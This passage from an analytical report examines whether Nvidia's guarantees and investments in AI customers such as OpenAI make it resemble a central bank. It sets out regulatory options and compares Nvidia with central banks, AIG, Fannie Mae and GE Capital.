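American banks face a much stricter rule. A large bank generally can't have more than 25% of its core capital at risk with one customer. By that standard, a bank would need $420 billion of capital to give OpenAI the full $105 billion guarantee that Nvidia agreed to in Ohio, and no American bank has that much. Nvidia could sign because it isn't a bank and the limit doesn't apply to it. The full amount may never be outstanding at once, but even half would require $210 billion of capital.

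The Council might reach part of the business in two ways. One is the act's anti-evasion clause, which lets the Council have the Federal Reserve supervise a company's financial activities if the company has organised itself to escape the law. The clause would be hard to use here because Nvidia was a chip company long before it started guaranteeing rent.

The other option is to designate a separate finance company. In 2013 the Council designated GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, although its parent also made jet engines and power turbines. The Council removed the designation in 2016, after GE Capital had sold most of its business. Nvidia has no comparable lending arm, but the financing company planned in the August partnerships would borrow money to buy chips and lease them out, so it might count as predominantly financial. It would also have to become large enough for its failure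 to threaten the financial system.

Congress could change the law so that a large guarantor falls under supervision whatever else it sells. A simple version would make Nvidia put its guarantees into a subsidiary with its own capital. Banks typically have to hold capital of at least 8% against a corporate loan, which on $118 billion of guarantees would be about $9.4 billion. Nvidia could easily afford that. But 8% works for a bank with thousands of borrowers, and most of Nvidia's guarantees depend on OpenAI, so the subsidiary would need far more to survive an OpenAI default.

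### Supervising the lenders instead

Existing law lets regulators supervise the companies that lend against Nvidia's promises. They could start by adding up how much banks, insurers and funds have lent against AI chips and how much of that lending Nvidia supports. The January letter asked the Council's AI working group, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a month earlier, to open a formal investigation with the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury that can compel financial companies to hand over data. Nvidia can disclose how much it has guaranteed, but only the lenders' records would show who is relying on those guarantees.

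Bank supervisors could then check whether banks are treating Nvidia's guarantees as safer than they are. Suppose a neocloud has a 20% chance of default and Nvidia has a 1% chance of being unable to pay. A bank that treats these risks as unrelated will put the chance of both at 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2%. But if Nvidia could fail only in a slump, when 80% of neoclouds default, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%, four times as high. The bank would also lose more when both failed, because it would be selling the neocloud's chips when few buyers wanted them.

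Stress tests are designed to catch this mistake. The Federal Reserve already makes large banks estimate their losses in an imagined recession, and it could add a scenario in which computing rents halve, used chips become nearly worthless and Nvidia can't honour all its guarantees. The limit on lending to one customer can also help, because a large bank that relies on an eligible guarantee generally has to count the loan as exposure to the guarantor. This keeps any one bank from depending too much on Nvidia, but many banks could still have smaller exposures to it at the same time.

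Bank supervisors would still see only part of the market. State regulators oversee American insurers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees many private credit funds, mainly to protect investors. The Council can recommend tougher standards to these agencies but can't order them to act. Bank supervisors can examine banks' loans to private credit funds, which would give them some influence over funds they don't regulate.

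Because Nvidia is a listed company, the SEC could also ask it for more detail, such as a yearly table of its guarantees showing when each begins, how quickly it shrinks and which tenant it depends on. The table would cost Nvidia very little to produce. It would let lenders judge the risk for themselves and provide much of the transparency Reed asked for.

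## September 2025 to December 2026: the central-bank comparison, function by function

The news site The Information was comparing Nvidia to a central bank by autumn 2025, around the time Nvidia offered to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By August 2026, Wall Street investors often used the label as a half-joking nickname, according to 财联社's *隐藏在财报后的真相* ("The truth hidden behind the results", 2026).

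Writers who made the comparison that month meant different things by it. The *Washington Examiner* focused on Nvidia's cash. It cited a projection that Nvidia would have about $150 billion left after expenses and investments in the year to January 2027, and said the company used this money to influence nearly every part of the AI industry. *Le Figaro*, as summarized by 金融界, focused more on the chips, pointing out that GPUs can now serve as security for loans, which makes them financial assets as well as equipment.

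By November, writers were using the label as a warning. Al-Eqtisadiah's *"بنك الذكاء الاصطناعي المركزي"* (2026) ("The central bank of AI"), a Saudi newspaper's summary of a CNBC report, says Nvidia got the name because it had promised billions of dollars to other companies. A week later, the Wall Street Journal used "central bank" in a headline. Uberti and colleagues wrote that much of the AI industry now depended on Nvidia's generosity, and that investors were wondering who would get hurt if the money stopped.

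Dayen compared Nvidia to a commercial bank instead, with chip purchases acting as deposits that Nvidia lends against. This fairly describes where the money comes from, since Google's and Microsoft's purchases help pay for Nvidia's support of the neoclouds that compete with them. But depositors can ask for their money back, while a customer who pays Nvidia $100 gets a chip and has no further claim on the money. If Nvidia puts $20 of it into a start-up that fails, its shareholders lose $20 and the customer still has the chip. Nvidia therefore can't suffer a run of the kind that destroyed Jay Cooke's bank in 1873.

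### Kedrosky's three functions

Paul Kedrosky has made the most detailed case for the comparison. The day after Huang's return, he complained that people had understood Nvidia's role "too narrowly and figuratively", and named three things it does as a central bank.

Kedrosky says Nvidia provides stimulus by investing in customers, taking part in circular financing and letting buyers pay later. It has also created something like a currency peg, a promise to hold a currency at a fixed price, by promising to support the value of used GPUs. This makes lenders more willing to accept the chips as collateral, because they worry less that the chips will lose their value before the loan is repaid. Finally, under Huang it made a credible commitment to be "dovish", a term for central bankers who favour low interest rates and easy credit. Investors care whether Nvidia's support will continue, and Kedrosky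 thought that was less likely under a new chief executive.

The table below adds the other main features of a central bank to his list.

| Feature | Central bank | Nvidia | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Creates money at almost no cost | Makes chips from costly, scarce parts | Weak |
| Stimulus | Eases credit, mainly in slumps | Funds customers during a boom | Partial |
| Price of credit | Moves interest rates for nearly everyone | Lowers the rate for borrowers it chooses | Partial |
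| Collateral | Publishes a list of what it will lend against | Makes the chips that lenders find easiest to accept | Fairly strong |
| Peg | Buys its own currency with its reserves | Offers to cover some losses on used chips | Weak |
| Promise of future support | Can create the money to keep it | Needs profits to keep it | Strong in a boom |
| Last-resort lending | Lends in a panic, on strict terms | Supports buyers in a boom, on easy terms | Weak |
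| Mandate and accountability | Has legal duties to the public | Has duties to shareholders | Very weak |
| Independence | Has some legal protection from politicians | Has none | Very weak |
| Exit | Residents can hardly avoid its currency | Large labs can switch suppliers | Partial |

### Issuing money and making chips

In the spring of 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the Federal Reserve expanded its assets from about $4.2 trillion to about $7.1 trillion in three months. It bought bonds and made loans, mostly with newly created money.

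Nvidia can't expand the supply of chips the way a central bank can expand the supply of money. At its current margin, it has to buy about $250 million of wafers, memory and other parts and services to make another $1 billion of products, and it has to order them months or years ahead from suppliers that may have sold out.

Nvidia's margin looks a little like seigniorage, the profit a government makes by issuing money that costs less to produce than it is worth, but it is proportionally smaller. Printing a $100 note costs roughly ten cents, while Nvidia spends about $25 to make products it sells for $100. Nvidia also has competitors, including Google, that supply about a third of new AI computing power, whereas a central bank has no rival issuers of its currency.

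Computing capacity is best described as a scarce input that every AI company needs, which gives its main supplier plenty of power. The Washington Examiner calls it the currency of the AI revolution, but people use a currency to pay for things, state prices and store wealth, and computing does none of these well. Cloud companies quote prices and pay Nvidia in dollars. Unused computing time can't be saved, and chips wear out or become obsolete. Lenders accept GPUs as security, but they also accept aircraft and oil, which aren't money.

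### Stimulus and the price of credit

Kedrosky's examples of stimulus are closer to what a finance ministry does. Governments provide fiscal stimulus by spending money or giving it away, while central banks provide monetary stimulus by making it cheaper to borrow. Nvidia's investments in its customers are more like fiscal stimulus, because most central banks have no power to buy shares in a particular company just to help it grow. Kedrosky recognises the fiscal element when he compares Nvidia to a central bank "wedded to Congress".

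Nvidia's chips stimulate investment by making it easier to borrow for data centres. The technology investor Gavin Baker estimates that the owners of a $50 billion data centre with Nvidia's chips need to put up only $15 billion and can borrow the rest, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达快成整个AI行业的“央行”了* (2026) ("Nvidia has almost become the 'central bank' of the whole AI industry"). If lenders would otherwise cover only half the cost, the same $15 billion would be enough for a $30 billion data centre, so easier borrowing lets the owners build two-thirds more.

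A lender wants at least what it could earn on a safe investment, plus something extra for the risk that the borrower will default. Central banks mostly influence the safe rate, while a loan guarantee reduces the extra charge for risk.

Suppose a neocloud has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default. They expect to lose 3% a year on average, so if safe investments pay 4%, they need to charge at least 7%. If Nvidia guarantees the loan and the lenders are sure it will pay, they can charge about 4%. If the central bank then raises the safe rate by two percentage points, the neocloud with the guarantee pays about 6%, and a similar one without it pays about 9%. The guarantee saves one neocloud about three points, which is more than the rate increase adds, but the rate increase raises costs for both companies and for everyone else with a new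 loan.

Nvidia has to decide which companies deserve credit every time it gives a guarantee, a decision central banks usually try to avoid. Baker regards this as an advantage because Nvidia can help other companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, though a neocloud that Nvidia turned down might disagree.

Nvidia's ability to lower other companies' borrowing costs also depends on what lenders think of Nvidia. Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, cites a Financial Times report that the cost of insuring the debts of several large technology companies, including Nvidia, had recently reached record highs. If Nvidia guaranteed too much debt, its guarantees would be worth less. The Federal Reserve doesn't have this problem with debts in dollars because it can create dollars, although creating too many may cause inflation.

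Nvidia also times its stimulus differently from a central bank, which is expected to tighten credit in a boom to limit the risk of a crash. William McChesney Martin, who ran the Federal Reserve in the 1950s and 1960s, compared the Fed to a chaperone who takes away the punch bowl just as the party is warming up. In 2026, Nvidia was making credit easier while customers were still queuing for chips. Its customers took an average of 60 days to pay their bills, up from 45, 财联社 reports.

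### Which chips lenders accept

Central banks also influence lending through the list of assets they accept as collateral. A commercial bank is more willing to hold an asset on the list because it can always borrow against it. Other lenders then become more willing to accept the asset too.

Nvidia has a similar influence over loans for AI equipment. The newsletter Fintech Brain Food, drawing on the financial writer Marc Rubinstein, says Nvidia's designs and its CUDA software determine which computing equipment lenders consider "bankable". A lender that might have to seize chips and resell them wants a model that thousands of companies already know how to use. Nvidia's offer to support resale values gives lenders another reason to prefer its chips.

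Nvidia's influence over which chips lenders will finance is one of its closest resemblances to a central bank, though writers have paid it less attention than the company's investments and guarantees. But Nvidia doesn't decide this alone. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone have raised tens of billions of dollars for computing that relies on Broadcom's custom chips, so a rival with a strong enough backer can get its chips financed too.

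### How a peg fails

Thailand held its currency, the baht, at about 25 to the US dollar for more than a decade. When investors began to sell baht in 1997, its central bank had to buy baht to hold up the price, paying in dollars, which it could not create. By the end of June it had promised so many dollars for later delivery that less than $3 billion of its reserves was still free. It gave up the peg on 2 July. By January 1998 a dollar bought more than 50 baht.

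Once investors suspect that reserves are running short, they have good reason to sell the currency quickly, while the central bank is still paying the old price. Their sales use up the remaining reserves, so a peg that has looked solid for years can fail within weeks.

Nvidia's support for chip values is also a promise to pay dollars, and its reserves are its cash and future profits, which would shrink in the same slump that made used chips cheap. So far the promise is much smaller than a currency peg and looks more like an insurance policy for selected lenders. A peg protects everyone who holds the currency, while Nvidia has offered to support up to 25% of some projects' financing, and a company that bought its chips with its own money would get nothing.

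Nvidia also brings out new chips that reduce the value of the old ones. If an old chip cost $30,000 and a new one costs $40,000 but does four times as much work, anyone who can get the new chip pays $10,000 for as much work as the old one does. The old chip should then sell for no more than $10,000, and probably for less, because it uses more electricity for the same work.

If Nvidia had guaranteed that the old chip would be worth $12,000, launching the new one would cost it at least $2,000 for each old chip covered. It would still want to launch, because at a 75% margin it makes $30,000 on every new chip, enough to pay $2,000 on each of 15 old ones. Nvidia could protect the value of old chips by slowing its releases, but Google and AMD would keep improving their own chips. A central bank rarely has such a strong incentive to undermine its own currency peg.

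The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 crisis, thinks companies overestimate how long chips keep their value. He objects to accounts that spread a chip's cost over six years, and The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market* reports that he doubts the assumptions about resale values for the same reason. Stratechery quotes Huang's reply that Nvidia's software keeps making installed chips more useful and that owners can easily move them to other work.

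Recent prices support Huang. Fintech Brain Food reports that an H100 rented for $2.71 an hour in August 2026, up from $1.96 the previous November, and that CoreWeave has customers under contract until 2029 for the A100, a chip from 2020. But the argument about the $10,000 limit doesn't apply during a shortage, because a buyer who can't get a new chip may pay a lot for an old one. Burry's prediction is about what happens when new chips are easy to buy, and nobody has been able to test it since Nvidia began offering this support.

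### A promise to stay generous

Kedrosky's point about credible promises is stronger. In July 2012 investors feared that the euro would break up and were charging Spain and Italy very high interest rates. Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. The bank then announced a programme to buy the bonds of governments in trouble. Interest rates fell sharply, though the bank never bought any bonds under the programme.

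Nvidia's guarantees had a similar effect on a smaller scale, making it easier for customers to borrow before Nvidia had paid anything. Huang also kept telling investors to expect more. Asked in August about Nvidia's investments, he said his only regret was not putting more money into the AI labs sooner, according to Cailian Press (财联社).

The promise depended heavily on Huang. Within a week of his resignation, Kress sounded more cautious about new deals. Draghi's personality mattered too, but a council voted on the policy, and his successor inherited the power to create euros. Nvidia's next chief executive may inherit much lower profits. Investors could reasonably expect Nvidia's support while business was good, when they needed it least.

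### Bagehot's rule

Walter Bagehot published *Lombard Street* seven years after the failure of Overend, Gurney, a large London finance house, set off a panic. His rule for a crisis was to lend freely to sound borrowers, on good collateral and at a high rate.

Under the rule, the central bank makes clear that it will lend freely, so people have no need to rush for cash. It lends only to sound borrowers with good collateral, which rescues firms that are only short of cash and lets hopeless ones fail. It charges a high interest rate to keep away borrowers who could manage without help and to give the others a reason to repay quickly.

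The Federal Reserve followed part of this advice when it rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008. It offered a loan of up to $85 billion on harsh terms. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above the rate that banks charged one another, and the government took almost 80% of the company. People still disagree about whether AIG was sound.

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio breaks nearly every part of the rule. Nvidia gave the guarantee during a boom. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, and Kress justified support for the labs by saying their demand for computing had outgrown their finances and credit. The guarantee reduces the cost of finance instead of adding a penalty. It also gives OpenAI a reason to rely on Nvidia until its own credit improves, for up to 20 years. As for collateral, the building will contain mostly Nvidia's products, which would lose value in the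 same slump that would stop OpenAI paying its rent.

Bagehot was advising a lender in a panic. Nvidia follows other rules when it wants to sell chips, which weakens the comparison with a central bank but is no criticism of Nvidia. *Jensen Huang Faces Congress. Can Washington Afford to Take Him On?* (Averre, 2026) reports Nvidia's estimate that each generation of its equipment on the Ohio campus could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That revenue gives Nvidia a strong reason to help OpenAI find a building while OpenAI is buying chips. In a slump, when OpenAI might cancel its orders, Nvidia would have less to gain by helping, although it might still help to avoid paying out on its guarantees.

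Nvidia comes closest to Bagehot's lender of last resort with its promise to rent capacity that cloud companies can't sell. The promise would give those companies cash just as other customers were leaving. But it covers only companies that signed up beforehand, up to agreed amounts, while a lender of last resort should help any sound borrower with good collateral. CoreWeave has such an agreement, but lenders were still charging it about 15% on its unsecured bonds in late November. Those lenders evidently didn't expect Nvidia to protect them whatever happened.

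Several companies in the industry offer guarantees, so even Rubinstein's description of Nvidia as the "guarantor of last resort", which Fintech Brain Food repeats, goes too far. Hoffman writes that Broadcom supported Anthropic in much the same way a few weeks before Nvidia's deal with OpenAI became public. OpenAI may still have had few alternatives for a project as large as the one in Ohio.

### Duty, independence and exit

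The Federal Reserve's goals concern the whole economy, so it can do its job by helping banks in a crisis even if it makes no money from it. Nvidia's directors can support a struggling customer if they think doing so will eventually benefit shareholders, and American law gives them wide discretion to make that judgement. But nobody could take them to court for letting a sound neocloud fail because a rescue looked like a bad investment.

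The Federal Reserve also has to disclose more about its decisions than Nvidia does. It publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings three weeks later, and since 2010 the law has required it to name banks about two years after they borrow from its regular lending facility. Nvidia reports its total guarantees every quarter, as securities law requires, but it doesn't publish who applied for support, whom it turned down or why. It keeps its allocation of chips just as private.

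Many countries protect central banks from politicians because a government facing an election likes cheap credit. President Richard Nixon pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election, and high inflation followed, though the pressure was only one of its causes. Federal Reserve governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and by law the president can remove them only "for cause". Even so, President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, and she had to go to court to stay.

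Nvidia has no such protection, and in November 2026 Trump openly lobbied for Huang's return and took credit for it. Averre argues that the president's personal backing also makes it harder for Congress to hold Huang to account. A central bank is supposed to be fairly independent of the president and answerable to the legislature, whereas after November Nvidia looked dependent on the president and hard for Congress to oversee.

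Leaving Nvidia is also much easier than leaving a currency. A shopkeeper in Ohio who gave up the dollar would still need dollars to pay taxes, staff and suppliers. An AI lab can move one model to Google's chips and leave the rest where they are. Anthropic already uses several makers' chips, and Stratechery says OpenAI is becoming less dependent on CUDA, at least for running its models. Switching is much harder for a small company whose software works only on CUDA, but it can still rent a model from a lab that runs on other chips.

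But Nvidia's customers couldn't all leave at once. Baker says Nvidia has secured 70–80% of the supply chain's capacity. That figure may be too high, given how fast Google's chip supply has grown, but rivals couldn't replace Nvidia's output in a year. A single large customer can therefore bargain with Nvidia by threatening to leave, while the industry as a whole will depend on Nvidia for some time. In that limited respect, the industry resembles a group of countries that share a currency.

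### Does it matter that Nvidia is a private company?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it describes Nvidia's effects, not its legal status. They can argue that Nvidia's lack of a mandate from Congress hardly matters if borrowers, lenders and investors all watch the company the way banks watch the Federal Reserve.

History gives them some support. When Bagehot wrote his book, the Bank of England was a private company with shareholders, and it remained one until 1946. Thomson Hankey, one of its directors, strongly objected to the idea that it had a duty to lend in a panic. Bagehot argued that it had this duty, whatever its directors preferred, because everyone already relied on it.

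The United States had no central bank during the panic of 1907, and the banker J. Pierpont Morgan did much of the job himself. He had his associates inspect the books of troubled financial companies, declined to save the Knickerbocker Trust and organised loans for another large trust company. Techstrong.it compares Huang to Morgan for a different reason, saying Morgan made it possible to finance heavy industry and Huang is trying to do the same for AI.

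Morgan's rescue also shows the danger of relying on a private rescuer. During the panic, his company US Steel bought a competitor, Tennessee Coal and Iron, after President Theodore Roosevelt agreed not to object on antitrust grounds. Morgan may well have prevented a worse crash, but the purchase was also good for his company. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later, partly because it did not want the country to depend on one rich man again.

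So private ownership doesn't settle whether Nvidia is like a central bank. Morgan and the Bank of England earned the comparison by lending in a panic, when other lenders had stopped, and Nvidia hasn't yet faced one. Effects also depend more on legal powers than the defence implies. Investors believed Draghi because the law allowed his bank to create euros. Nvidia's promises can have the same effect only while investors expect it to have enough dollars.

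On present evidence, the comparison describes Nvidia's influence during the boom quite well. Nvidia's money and promises changed who could borrow, how much they could build and what investors expected. The comparison would be misleading in a slump, because it suggests somebody has both the means and the duty to step in.

### What to call Nvidia instead

Axios calls Nvidia the AI industry's "supplier, banker and kingmaker", which is accurate enough and rightly puts chip supply first. Several other writers have made more specific comparisons, mostly with companies that got into trouble in 2008.

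Hoffman compares Nvidia's guarantee to a parent cosigning the lease on a child's first flat. She also takes seriously the comparison with AIG, which had promised to cover losses on mortgage investments. AIG's good credit rating made those investments look safe, as Nvidia's now does for some AI debt. But AIG ran out of cash before most of the losses arrived, because its contracts required it to hand over collateral when the investments lost value or its own rating fell. The Ohio guarantees, which make up most of Nvidia's total, pay out only if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia's huge business also produces cash, although it would suffer in a slump that made OpenAI default.

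Fintech Brain Food prefers to compare Nvidia to Fannie Mae, a company that American mortgage lenders depended on. Fannie Mae set standards for mortgages, bought those that met them and guaranteed the payments to investors. The newsletter mainly argues that such a system can fail without a collapse in demand. It says the trouble in American housing began when house-price growth slowed from about 15% a year to 8%, because many borrowers had counted on refinancing against a more valuable house. AI labs that pay their bills by raising money at ever higher valuations could have a similar problem if their growth slowed.

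Nvidia's effect on lenders is more like Fannie Mae's than a central bank's. But most of Nvidia's guarantees depend on OpenAI, while Fannie Mae's were spread across millions of mortgages. Nvidia also makes the chips, whereas Fannie Mae, as the newsletter points out, didn't build houses.

A supplier's finance arm is the best description of Nvidia's role, because Nvidia makes the products it finances. General Electric and General Motors used their finance arms to help customers buy their products, and Nvidia supports customers for the same reason. Morgan Stanley calls the arrangement "Balance-Sheet-as-a-Service", but the practice dates back to the nineteenth century, when makers of farm machinery let farmers pay after the harvest.

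Huang has defended Nvidia's bank-like role by calling the company a "highly informed investor", according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达要当“AI央行”？* (2026) ("Does Nvidia want to be AI's central bank?"). Nvidia is well informed, since it sees its customers' orders and construction plans long before an outside lender does. But it earns so much on each sale that it can profit from backing a customer that a careful bank would refuse. Its backing is therefore weaker evidence that a company is sound than a bank's decision to lend its own money.

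The main alternative to the central-bank comparison is to call Nvidia a systemically important firm that nobody supervises. It is largely true that nobody supervises it. Weiss Ratings' *Why Nvidia Is Becoming the Bank Behind the AI Boom*, an article for investors, likens Nvidia to a shadow bank, a company that provides credit outside the regulated banking system.

Supervisors also know little about the lenders around Nvidia. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the Federal Reserve has studied banks and mortgages since 2008, and now needs better data on who is financing AI and better models of how losses would spread. The Next Web reports that the Bank of England has warned that banks can see very little of their own indirect exposure to AI companies. According to Fintech Brain Food, the SEC decided in August that many data-centre bonds don't count as asset-backed securities, so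 their issuers don't have to keep part of the risk, as post-2008 rules would otherwise require.

The evidence that Nvidia is systemically important is weaker, because nobody has shown that its debts and promises could cause sound lenders to fail. But a supplier's finance arm can become systemically important, so Nvidia could come to fit both descriptions. By 2008, GE Capital was so large and relied so much on short-term loans that the US government agreed that November to guarantee up to $139 billion of its debt. Nvidia funds its support mostly from profits, so it is less likely to run out of cash suddenly. Its position would become more like GE Capital's if its guarantees grew much faster than its profits, or if it borrowed heavily to finance its customers.
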